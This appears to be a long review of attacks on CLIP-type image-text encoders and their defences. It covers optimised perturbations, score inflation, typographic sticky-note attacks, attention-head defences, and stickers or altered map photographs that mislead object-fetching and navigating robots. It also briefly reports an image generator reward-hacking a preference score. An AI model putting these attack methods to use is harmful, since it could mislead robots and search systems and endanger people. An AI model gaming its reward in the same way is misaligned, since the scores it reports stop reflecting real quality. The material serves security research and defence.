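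None of the 27 combinations of encoder and budget across the two studies reached the reference level of 5.371. Three came close, all at a budget of 64/255: TeCoA scored 5.24 in the first study, and TeCoA and PMG scored 4.98 and 4.90 in the second. When Yang and Zhou repeated the half-and-half calibration on other images, they got a reference level of 4.65, which all three exceed. They count these cases as undecided, which is reasonable because the two reference levels are further apart than any of the three scores is from 5.371.

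### Why fine-tuned encoders give more evidence

Adversarial fine-tuning makes an encoder respond less to faint pixel patterns. An attacker then has to make changes that look more like the target, and other models are more likely to respond to those too. This fits the earlier finding that optimising a noise image to match a text produces recognisable features on fine-tuned CLIP models and mostly noise on ordinary ones.

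Studies of other models give similar evidence. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) optimised changes to images using neural networks that predict activity in the brain's visual areas. Standard networks produced uninterpretable noise. Robust networks needed larger changes, but the changes that targeted a face-responsive brain area made the images look more or less face-like. This effect carried over to other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made on adversarially trained classifiers transfer better than those made on standard ones, and attributes this to meaningful features that the models share.

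Yang and Zhou's experiment cannot confirm this explanation. They compared existing encoders, which differ in more than robustness, rather than training matched pairs. They also could not verify how strong the attacks in FARE's training were.

The choice of judge also affects the result. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), images optimised on ordinary CLIP had little effect on chatbots with fine-tuned encoders such as FARE and TeCoA, while images optimised on one fine-tuned encoder transferred better to the others. A judge from the same family as the attacked encoder could therefore make an attack look more meaningful than it is. The ResNet-50 judge is an ordinary classifier, so this cannot explain the high values for TeCoA and PMG.

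### Whether a higher score means more evidence

A longer attack can raise the score without adding evidence. Yang and Zhou ran 100 steps of PGD on ordinary CLIP at 64/255, using a separate set of images. The cosine rose from 0.49 with the standard 20-step attack to 0.63, but the independent evidence fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.61. On TeCoA at the same budget, the cosine rose from 0.32 to 0.45 and the evidence fell from 5.02 to 4.59. The evidence rose in only one of the six combinations they tested, TeCoA at 16/255, where it went from 3.16 to 3.46.

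Under the same attack, the rank correlation between images' gains in cosine similarity and their gains in evidence was between 0.24 and 0.51 for fine-tuned encoders, and between −0.04 and 0.00 for ordinary CLIP. A rank correlation is 1 when the two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

The zero correlation for ordinary CLIP doesn't rule out a small link, because most values of S were close to zero and the two judges agreed only loosely on which images had higher values. The fine-tuned encoders do show a link, but it is modest. Even a correlation of 0.51 means that one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

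Comparing scores between encoders works even worse. In the first study, ranking the encoders by average cosine exactly reversed their ranking by evidence. Ordinary CLIP had the highest cosine and the least evidence, and TeCoA had the opposite. Before the second study, the researchers predicted that this reversal would hold across all six encoders, but the correlation between cosine and evidence was 0.03. Among the five CLIP models alone it would be −0.7, so most of the difference came from SigLIP, which had both the lowest cosine and the least evidence.

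Cosines from different encoders are probably not comparable, because training does not fix their absolute level. If a defence lowers the attacked cosine from 0.43 to 0.19, that does not show the encoder is safer unless the cosines of genuine matches are also known.

In a later check, Yang and Zhou tried to predict whether the target would reach the judge's top five. A model given only the encoder and the budget ranked a random success above a random failure 82.9% of the time. Adding the gain in cosine similarity raised this to 83.9%. They recommend that papers limit any claim based on cosine similarity to the encoder that produced it, and also report an independent measure calibrated with real targets and random labels.

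### Similarity as a measure of image quality

The same circularity can arise when nobody intends to deceive. Developers use CLIP scores to judge image generators, and sometimes to steer or train them. *GLIDE* (2021) compared two ways of steering a generator towards a caption, one of which followed CLIP's gradient. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than the alternative, and the researchers suspected that it was producing adversarial examples. They asked people to compare the images and converted their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

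| Method | Realism | Match with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP guidance | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Alternative guidance | 82.7 | 110.9 |

People preferred the alternative on both counts. CLIP guidance did make the images match their captions better than no guidance, so part of the rise in the score reflected a real improvement, but the score wrongly ranked CLIP guidance above the alternative.

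Training an image generator to maximise such a score can also raise the score without improving the images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator to maximise HPS, a version of CLIP adjusted to predict which images people prefer. HPS rose, but the generator did worse on separate measures of whether the right objects were in the right places. The images had oversaturated colours, duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. The researchers also paired 202 flawed images with clean ones for the same prompts. HPS scored the clean image higher in only 108 pairs, barely more than the 101 expected by chance.

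Rewards that did not use CLIP, such as an object detector, led to the same kinds of flaws. Training with HPS still raised the generator's overall result on a separate benchmark from 0.28 to 0.36. A generator is mostly limited to producing things that look like pictures. This probably limits how far an image's score can drift from its content, but the limit doesn't apply to an attacker who changes pixels directly.

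Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, inflated the score on purpose. They extended the work on CLIPMasterPrints, in which one image matches many captions, and presented it as an attack on CLIPScore as a measure of image quality. Starting from a picture of sunflowers, they minimised

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\alpha\operatorname{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_N)+\beta L_{\text{pixel}},$$

where sᵢ is the image's cosine with caption i. The first term raises the average cosine. The second penalises uneven scores, so that a few easy captions do not dominate. The third penalises pixel values outside a chosen range.

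With the titles of ten famous artworks as captions, the average cosine was about 0.66, and the highest was 0.709, for the "Mona Lisa". The real artworks score only about 0.3, so CLIPScore would rank the altered sunflowers above Leonardo's painting as a picture of the "Mona Lisa".

Chen and colleagues say their images keep high visual quality, but their evidence is a set of printed examples. The pixel term keeps values within a range but, unlike a perturbation budget, does not keep them close to the original picture. The inflated scores do not depend on the claim about visual quality.

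They also found that the high scores depend heavily on colour. Converting the altered images to greyscale cut their cosine similarities by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. At those rates, an altered image's score of 0.66 would fall to 0.24, and an original's score of 0.30 would fall to 0.27. They built a detector that flags an image when greyscale conversion lowers its score by more than both a set amount and a set proportion, and they report 91% accuracy.

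That figure is probably optimistic, because they appear to have tuned both thresholds on the same images they used for testing. They argue that an attacker who evaded the detector would lose much of the score, but they did not test this. An attacker could include a greyscale copy in the optimisation, much as Zhang and colleagues did with JPEG compression.

### Systems that act on the score

An attack can still work on a system that uses the attacked encoder, even though an independent model such as a ResNet-50 would find no trace of the target in the image. A search engine that ranks images by cosine similarity and a robot that accepts any match above a threshold both act on L1 alone. With a threshold of 0.35, ordinary CLIP would accept the average image from the 4/255 attack, which scores 0.43, and reject a typical photograph of the real object, which scores 0.3.

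A change that carries almost nothing of the target can help the attacker, because a person will probably see only the original subject, and a content filter built on another model may also classify the picture by that subject. The separate classifier in *Adversarial Illusions* still labelled most of the altered photographs correctly. Comparing its labels with the attacked encoder's would have exposed most of the errors, but this requires running both models. With a fine-tuned encoder, the attacker needs larger changes, which other models and perhaps people are more likely to detect.

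An attacker doesn't always need to hide the change. Freiberger and colleagues point out that search engines collect images automatically and that many websites accept uploads without review. A strange-looking image could then displace the correct results in searches for a list of censored topics, or advertise one product to people searching for another brand.

A defender also cannot assume that an attacked image will mislead only the models it was optimised on. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) optimised images on several public CLIP models at once and misled six commercial chatbots in 22% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the task.

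## Why does a written label mislead the encoder without any optimisation?

In a typographic attack, someone puts a readable word, which can be handwritten, in the picture or scene. This moves the image embedding towards the text embedding of that word, so a photograph of a clock next to a note with "taxi" written on it may match "taxi" better than "clock".

The attack works because CLIP's image encoder has learned to read text in images. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as a brand name or a book title, so reading probably helps the encoder match images to captions during training. The contrastive loss doesn't distinguish a word that names the object from one that just appears next to it.

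### The discovery in 2021

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder. Many respond to one subject in several forms. One neuron responds to photographs, comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. In an example on OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* page, CLIP classifies a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs are added to the image.

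The researchers also made pictures of single words and compared the encoder's responses to them. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", so the response depends on a word's meaning as well as its shape. They found no such link to meaning for words in non-Latin scripts, so a label in Arabic or Chinese would probably have had little effect on these early models.

To measure the attack, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The text changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful when the target became the top label.

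| Written text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The best attack had a 97% success rate. That rate doesn't apply to an arbitrary word, because the researchers searched for texts that worked well. The predicted labels came from a simple classifier trained on the image encoder's output, without a text encoder, so the error must already be in the image encoder.

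### Ninety-nine encoders compared

The largest test with real handwriting is SCAM, a set of 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of objects. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) put a sticky note with an unrelated English word next to each object. They then made two more versions of every photograph, one with the writing covered and one with the same word typed on the note. For each picture, the encoder had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

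Across 99 encoders, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and typed words lowered it by 36. The encoders differed widely:

| Encoder | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RN50x64 | 99.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
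| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, trained on a filtered part of CommonPool | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |

The first and last rows show the lowest and highest accuracies with handwriting among all 99 encoders. Each encoder had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would give 50%. An accuracy of 32% means the encoder chose the label on the note over the object about two times in three.

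The average drop understates the problem for capable encoders. Thirteen of the 99 models lost less than one point, but they were weak models that got only 73% to 91% right with the writing covered. Without them, the average drop would be about 30 points.

Training data makes a clear difference. On images with handwritten labels, a ViT-B/16 trained on unfiltered CommonPool, a large collection of web images and captions, scored 88.7%, while the same design trained only on the pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rated as good matches scored 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filtering passes the older model's weakness on to the new one. Comparisons with the LAION models are harder to interpret because those models also trained for much longer.

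Accuracy fell as the note covered more of the picture, but it did not depend noticeably on the encoder's size. Encoders that divide the image into smaller patches were generally easier to mislead.

A larger system can sometimes correct the encoder's mistake. The LLaVA chatbots in the test all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336×336 pixels, which scored 33.9% on its own. LLaVA scored 58.0% with a language model of 13 billion parameters and 84.9% with one of 34 billion, so the encoder's output must still contain information about the object.

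### The attention heads that carry the text

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces how the written word reaches the embedding. A transformer image encoder divides the picture into patches and processes a vector, or token, for each one. CLIP computes the final embedding from an additional summary token, called the cls token. Information moves from the patches to the summary token through attention heads, small units that each take a weighted mixture of the other tokens. The weights show which tokens a head draws on most.

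The researchers trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the written word from the summary token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. After the last layer, the classifier recovered the word with over 99% accuracy.

To find the heads responsible, they pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured how much of the summary token's attention to patches went to those with text:

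$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)},$$

where Aₜ(x) is the attention to patch t in picture x. In ViT-B, a few heads had scores more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The highest-scoring head also responded to some unaltered photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

High attention alone doesn't prove that a head causes the error. Hufe and colleagues therefore changed how the selected heads split their attention between the patches and the summary token itself. The written word's probability fell when the patches received less attention and rose when they received more.

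### What switching off those heads achieves

Dyslexify goes through the heads in order of their text score. It switches a head off if that improves accuracy on pictures with written labels, and stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by one percentage point. A switched-off head no longer adds anything to the summary token. The method needs no retraining, and it switched off 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L.

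The change raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with a false class name pasted in by 17 to 22 points across five model sizes. For ViT-L, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 72.2%, still below the 79.8% on pictures without the false name. The change lowered accuracy by less than one point on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures and by at most 1.7 points on two other standard datasets.

The loss in reading ability is much larger. When ViT-L had to match pictures of words to the right word in a short list, its accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. Across the five models and two list lengths, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where manipulation is a bigger risk than losing the ability to read. Skin-lesion diagnosis is one such case. False labels lowered a specialised CLIP model's accuracy on a melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify restored it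 to 81.4%.

A simpler defence, which finds the text with a separate detector and blurs it, did better on the ImageNet-100 test. ViT-L scored 75.1% with this defence, which had almost no effect on ordinary pictures. However, the detector has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the encoder once.

Dyslexify protects only the summary token, but chatbots such as LLaVA also use the patch tokens, which still carry the text. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, because written text has no gradient to follow, but an attacker could still try different words, sizes and positions until one works.

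Two later methods address some of these limits. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that attention shows which parts of a picture a head attends to, but not what information it passes on. They instead find the text-reading heads by analysing what each head's output represents, which requires no class labels. They report gains of up to 46.9%, with a loss of up to 1% on ordinary pictures. One version nearly eliminates that loss by suppressing a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that adjusting attention in this way also helps chatbots answer questions about pictures with misleading text.

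### Defense-Prefix

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left both encoders unchanged and altered the class descriptions instead. They trained one artificial word, written here as [DP], and put it before each class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". Training adjusts only that word's vector, to minimise

$$L=-\log p_{\text{DP}}(\text{true class}\mid\text{labelled image})+3\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{DP}}\big).$$

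The first term rewards the right answer when the picture carries a false label. The second keeps the prefix from changing the answers on ordinary pictures. In it, D_KL measures how much the class probabilities for the original picture differ without the prefix (p) and with it (p_DP).

On CLIP ViT-B/32, the prefix raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 64.5% on photographs with real labels, and from 34.6% to 44.2% on pictures with digital text. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.64 points. A separate prefix, trained for the CLIP model behind an object detector, also made the detector harder to mislead without retraining it.

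Hufe and colleagues compared the two defences on a ViT-L model:

| Test | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs with written labels (RTA-100) | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| 180 photographs with written labels (Disentangling) | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| 110 photographs with written labels (PAINT) | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
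| Ordinary food pictures | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary aircraft pictures | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Neither method is better on every test. The prefix's large lead in the second row is on a set with only 20 objects and 8 written words. Dyslexify leads on the largest and most varied of the three label sets.

Defense-Prefix doesn't reduce the encoder's ability to read, since a user can leave the prefix out. But it also leaves the labelled picture's embedding unchanged, so a system that compares images with one another, or uses descriptions without the prefix, gets no protection.

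### Labels and optimised images compared

A written label requires far less knowledge of the system than an optimised image, which requires the encoder's gradients, a related public encoder or many queries. For a label, the attacker needs a word that the encoder can read and some idea of what the system is looking for. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers in a simulated household, an attack that required no access to the robot's software. Other attacks fall between these two in the knowledge they require. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem and colleagues (2025) searched for misleading marks beyond the obvious class names, and the resulting attacks kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on other models.

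People can see a label, but they may not recognise it as an attack. Westerhoff and colleagues chose sticky notes partly because they are common in offices and shops. People may not notice an optimised change of 4/255 at all, and it contains no writing for a text detector to find.

Written labels are less sensitive than optimised changes to how a picture is taken. Nine people took the SCAM photographs with different phones, in varied light and from varied angles, and the handwriting still misled most encoders. The main limit is size, since a label has less effect when it fills less of the picture. The JPEG tests on ImageBind showed that optimised changes are more fragile.

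Fort found a similar weakness when he moved an optimised sticker. He altered the pixels of a "deer" sticker so that CLIP classified a picture carrying it as "automobile", then pasted the sticker onto other pictures. In his examples, CLIP correctly identified the subjects of those pictures. The pixel changes did not work on the new pictures and had also damaged the written word.

When both attacks were present in one picture, the most recent change usually determined CLIP's answer. Fort added a "truck" sticker to a picture of a cat, optimised the result towards "dog", added another "truck" sticker, and kept alternating. CLIP's answer repeatedly switched between "truck" and "dog".

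An optimised image can reach a higher score than an image with a written label. A photo of an apple with a note reading "iPod" still shows an apple, which does not support the match. A real iPod with the same note has both the right object and the right word, so the apple will rarely outscore it. This fits Fort's earlier result that adding the right word to the right object made CLIP more accurate. The limit is an inference, since SCAM reports accuracies and not cosines. An optimised image has no such limit, and even the 20-step attack on ordinary CLIP scored higher than a typical matching photograph.

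In an image search for "iPod", the labelled apple would therefore compete with real iPods, while an optimised image could rank above all of them. Raising a fixed threshold enough to exclude convincing labels would also exclude many real objects. A system could treat an unusually high score as a warning sign, but this would catch only optimised images, and an attacker could avoid detection by stopping the optimisation earlier.

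## What happens when a robot finds objects by image-text similarity?

A robot asked to "bring me the cup" has to find the cup and then grasp it. Many research robots use a contrastive encoder to find the requested object. If the encoder matches the wrong object to the request, the robot drives to that object and may pick it up.

### From request to grasp

In a typical modular design, separate programs handle separate steps:

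1. A detector outlines the objects in the camera image.
2. The system cuts out each object, and the image encoder embeds the cut-out, or crop.
3. The system computes the cosine between each crop and the text of the request. It treats a crop as the goal if its score is above a threshold or higher than the alternatives.
4. A depth camera gives the object's position, and the system writes the label into a map of the rooms.
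5. A planner reads the map and drives the robot to the labelled spot.
6. The arm grasps whatever is there.

The third step determines what the object is, and in the simplest versions nothing later checks the result.

Real systems use different parts of this design. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that clears objects off the floor. An overhead camera locates the nearest object, the robot drives up and takes a close-up, and CLIP picks the best match from two to five categories, such as "clothing" or "fruit". In 240 attempts, the camera located 92.5% of the objects, CLIP categorised 95.5% of those correctly, and the robot then handled 96.2% of the located objects successfully. These rates multiply to an overall success rate of 85%.

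CLIP did well partly because it had few names to choose from. On the same close-ups, it was right 70.7% of the time when choosing among the names of the ten objects in the room, and 52.3% when the list covered every room in the test. It most often erred by naming something in the background, because it scores the whole picture.

TidyBot only compares labels with one another. A robot searching a building usually also needs an absolute test of whether the object is in view, since it may not be. *CoWs on Pasture* (2022) introduced CLIP on Wheels, a family of systems that explore an unfamiliar place until they find a named object. Their object-finding methods require tuning a confidence threshold.

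Taguchi and Deguchi (2024), in *Online Embedding Multi-Scale CLIP Features into 3D Maps*, put the threshold on the map itself. Their robot uses no detector. It cuts each camera frame into 25 squares of three sizes, embeds each square, and stores the embedding with its position. For a request with text embedding y, the possible goals are

$$\{\,p_e : \cos(f_e,\,y)>\theta\,\},$$

where f_e is a stored embedding, p_e its position and θ the threshold. They set θ to 0.3 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.27 for ViT-L/14. If the robot has explored everywhere it can and still has no reachable goal, it lowers the threshold by 0.001 at a time until one appears. In 54 simulated searches, the robot reached the right kind of object or room 64.8% of the time with the smaller encoder and 87.0% with the larger one. They also ran the system on a real robot.

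*Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation* (2022) introduced VLMaps, which also stores embeddings instead of labels. It computes an embedding in CLIP's space for every pixel and projects it onto a top-down grid of the building. Anyone can then search the map for words that nobody chose in advance. A mismatched image in such a map might therefore have no effect for weeks, until someone searches for its target text.

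Some robots use CLIP without any of these steps. *Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) describes EmbCLIP, which feeds the output of CLIP's image encoder into a second network trained to choose moves such as "move ahead". EmbCLIP has no map and no similarity threshold. In its basic form, it receives the goal as a number that identifies an object type, so it never compares an image with a text. An image optimised to match "apple" could still confuse it, but the effect would depend on what the second network had learned.

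### How common the design is in 2026

Searching a map by image-text similarity is still common in research. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey of robot mapping, describes cosine similarity between an image patch and a text as the typical measure for free-text searches. *Offload or Overload* (2026) calls VLMaps popular and describes an updated version with CLIP embeddings on a small research robot. In *OVIP-SG* (2026), a real robot builds a searchable object map as it moves, finds the requested object in the map and drives to it.

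But newer systems don't always use plain cosine similarity. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes modular pipelines that use Grounding DINO, a detector that combines the text and the image inside one network instead of comparing two separate embeddings. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction and output actions, need neither a map nor a threshold. *Agentic Scene Policies* (2025) describes both CLIP-type maps and VLA models as current approaches, with the maps used in recent systems for navigation and for moving objects. These are all research systems, and it is unclear how many commercial robots use either approach.

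### The household sticker study

Iranmanesh and Liu tested how a false match affects HomeRobot, a simulated robot that finds an object in a furnished home, picks it up and takes it to a given destination. HomeRobot normally uses a detector called DETIC to outline and name objects. The researchers kept DETIC for the outlines and added CLIP to score each crop against the request. The highest-scoring crop becomes the goal if its score is above the threshold, whatever DETIC called it.

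The threshold of 0.28 was chosen from CLIP's scores in a sample of episodes without stickers, where the goal scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. A threshold below 0.25 would start to accept wrong objects, and one of 0.30 would reject almost every real goal.

The attack used a sticker printed with the goal's name, placed on a flat surface along the robot's expected route. The sticker was closer to the start than the real object, so the robot would usually see it first. An attack counted as successful if the robot picked up anything other than the goal.

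Most of the 1,199 available episodes were unusable because the robot failed even without a sticker. The researchers kept only those in which it could at least find the object, pick it up and carry it to the destination.

| First failure without a sticker | Episodes | Wrong object taken with a sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | 860 | Not tested |
| Picking it up | 159 | Not tested |
| Reaching the destination | 121 | Not tested |
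| Putting it down | 49 | 33 |
| None | 10 | 7 |

The robot took the wrong object in 40 of the 59 usable episodes (67.8%). It delivered the object in seven of these. In the other 33, it carried the object to the destination but did not put it down, a failure that also occurred before the attack. In the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the robot behaved as it had without the sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu attribute these failed attacks to poor views of the sticker, which kept its score below the threshold.

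In 37 of the 40 successes, the "wrong object" was the sticker itself. In the other three, the robot picked up a knife that stood in front of the sticker. CLIP scored the whole crop around the knife, which included the printed word. Wu and colleagues saw the same background error in TidyBot. These three cases are more worrying because a person who asked for a cup could be handed a knife.

The simulator also made grasping easier than it would be in a home. It attaches any object that is close enough to the gripper, without modelling contact. A real gripper might fail to lift a flat sticker, although it could pick up a cup or bottle with a sticker on it.

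### What the study does and does not establish

The study gives good evidence that a false match can pass through every later step of this robot. The 67.8% rate is harder to generalise because the 59 episodes are the 5% that this robot could mostly complete, and the stickers were in favourable places. The study also did not test a blank sticker or an unrelated word, which would have shown how often the robot goes for any new object on its route.

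The other main limit is that HomeRobot does not come with the CLIP stage. Iranmanesh and Liu say the original robot is not vulnerable to written words because DETIC does not use a joint image-text embedding. They did not test this claim, and Taguchi and Deguchi describe DETIC as using CLIP features for its categories.

Iranmanesh and Liu argue that the added stage is representative of systems such as EmbCLIP and TidyBot. Both use CLIP, but neither accepts an object when its cosine similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. The mapping robot from Taguchi and Deguchi is a closer match, and its thresholds of 0.27 and 0.3 are on either side of 0.28. Iranmanesh and Liu report that they also misled EmbCLIP in its navigation tasks, but they give no success rate.

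The clean gap between 0.25 and 0.28 may not hold in other homes either. *ActiveLang* (2026) analyzed 2,000 frames from a simulated office and averaged the OpenCLIP embeddings for each type of object. Even after averaging, the correct name did not always score highest.

### How a false label persists

The robot in the household study stores labels in a 3D grid with cells 5 centimetres wide. Once CLIP has labelled something as the goal, the planner reads that label in every later cycle, and nothing checks it again. In several episodes, the robot labelled the sticker as the goal early on, explored for several more seconds, and then returned to pick it up. The false label stayed in the map while the sticker was out of view.

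The sticker was back in view at each grasp, so the study has no example of a robot acting on a label after someone had removed the sticker. But the robot relied on the stored label in all 40 cases, and nothing in the design would have cleared that label.

Persistence helps an attack that works only from some angles. Suppose that each view of an object has a chance p of scoring above the threshold and that the views are independent. The chance of at least one false label in n views is

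$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With p = 0.1 and ten independent views, the chance of at least one success is 65%. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring camera frames look alike, but it would still exceed the 10% chance for a single view.

Iranmanesh and Liu propose that the map should accept a label only after several different views agree, though they have not tested this. In the same example, requiring three of the ten views to agree would cut the chance from 65% to 7%. This rule would do little against a sticker that is easy to read from most angles, because if p is 0.7, three or more of the ten views agree over 99% of the time.

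They also suggest running CLIP again just before the grasp, which would catch wrong labels caused by a single bad view. But in their own successful attacks, the sticker was visible at the time of the grasp, so a second check could easily have produced the same wrong label.

The effect of a single bad view also depends on how the map stores embeddings. Taguchi and Deguchi's map keeps every square as a separate entry, so one embedding above the threshold is enough to create a goal, and it stays in the map. Their planner looks for the shortest path to any goal, so a nearby false match slightly above the threshold could draw the robot away from a better match in the next room.

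Other maps combine the embeddings from many views. If nine views score 0.20 and one scores 0.43, their average score is only about 0.22. The cosine with the averaged embedding would be somewhat higher, because averaging embeddings that point in different directions shortens the vector. An attack on such a map would have to work from many angles.

### Could an optimised image do the same?

The stickers carried ordinary printed words, and nobody optimised their appearance. An optimised image might also mislead this kind of robot, although that is an inference. The similarity threshold would probably not prevent it, because the digital attacks described earlier raised CLIP's cosine similarity above 0.4, and the household robot accepted anything above 0.28.

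The attacker would not need such a high score. An object that starts between 0.17 and 0.25 has to gain only 0.03 to 0.11. In the earlier illustration of how small changes add up, changing every pixel value by 4/255 moved the cosine by 0.24. At that rate, a change of less than 2/255 would be enough. If the attacker controlled only a fifth of the crop, the same gain would take a change of up to about 9/255.

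No real goal in the study scored above 0.30, so a designer could cap accepted scores at, say, 0.32. But an attacker who knew or guessed the cap could get past it by stopping the optimisation early, in this case at 0.29.

A cap could also make the robot ignore a real object that carries its own name, such as a cereal box, because it may score higher than a plain one. The cap could make a printed attack harder, because the pattern's score would change with distance and angle, and the attacker would have to keep it within a narrow band. But if the robot's map keeps false labels, a single view within the band might be enough for the attack to succeed.

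Iranmanesh and Liu argue that a sticker can't score much higher than the real object, because CLIP compares both with the same text. This argument is weak even for stickers, since the shared text fixes only one of the two embeddings that determine each score. They also report no measured scores for the stickers. The argument clearly doesn't apply to optimised images, which can score well above real photographs of the target.

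The digital results might not carry over to a robot, because they come from other encoders or other versions of CLIP, and from attacks on the exact pixels that the encoder receives. In a robot, the detector first has to outline the altered object, and the system then crops and resizes it. A printed pattern would also have to still work despite distortion from the printer, the lighting, the viewing angle and the camera. An attacker who could alter the camera feed or the stored map would avoid most of these problems, but would need access to the robot's software.

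No published test appears to have attacked a complete object-fetching robot with an image gradient-optimised to match a chosen text. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) describes research on attacks against navigating robots in general as still limited. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024), optimised patches on objects lowered a simulated robot's success rate by 22.39% on average, but they were meant to disrupt navigation, not to match a text. *TRAP* (2026) and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also use optimised patterns, but against end-to-end policies, which have no similarity threshold to cross.

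### The closest test: altered photographs in a robot's map

*Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to this case. It describes an attack on LM-Nav, which guides an outdoor robot by landmarks such as "a stop sign" or "a white truck". LM-Nav's map is a network of places, each with a front and a rear photograph. A language model extracts the landmarks from the instruction, and CLIP ViT-L/14 scores how well each place matches each landmark.

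LM-Nav has no fixed threshold. It looks for the route with the best total of matches minus travel costs. If Q(i, v) is the best total for a robot that is at place v and has dealt with the first i landmarks, then

$$Q(i,v)=\max\Big\{Q(i-1,v)+P(v\mid \ell_i),\;\;\max_{w}\big[Q(i,w)-\alpha\,D(v,w)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here P(v | ℓᵢ) measures how well place v matches landmark i, D(v, w) is the penalty for travelling to v from a neighbouring place w, and α weights that penalty.

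The attacker chooses a false destination and finds the shortest path to it. The attacker then picks the places along it that already match the landmarks best and optimises their photographs towards the landmark texts. If other places still score higher, the attacker alters their photographs to lower their scores. The method uses the same squared-distance loss as *Unaligning Everything*, with up to 12,000 steps and a target cosine of 0.75. The changes to the photographs were typically two or three units out of 255.

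Islam and colleagues tested ten routes on each of two recorded maps:

| Result | Map with 278 places | Map with 241 places |
|---|---|---|
| Route ended somewhere other than intended | 100% | 100% |
| Altered places accepted as the landmarks | 91.7% | 79.9% |
| Overlap with the attacker's planned path | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Route ended at the attacker's destination | 90% | 30% |

The attack always changed the route, but it much less reliably made the route end where the attacker wanted. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the way LM-Nav adds up scores. When an altered photograph of an earlier landmark scored very high, the planner could end the route there instead of continuing to the false destination. This is another reason for an attacker to aim for a moderate score.

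This is evidence that optimised, text-targeted images can change the plans of a CLIP-based robot system. However, the researchers altered stored photographs rather than the scene, so an attacker would need write access to the map, and the hardest part of a physical attack remains untested. The experiment covered only route planning on recorded data, with no robot movement or grasping. The researchers suggest that physical patterns could have the same effect, but they did not test any.

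### Signs that vision-language models read

Written signs can also mislead robots that use large vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5. A language model proposed short phrases, using feedback on which ones had worked. A second search then adjusted the wording and colours together. Neither step used gradients.

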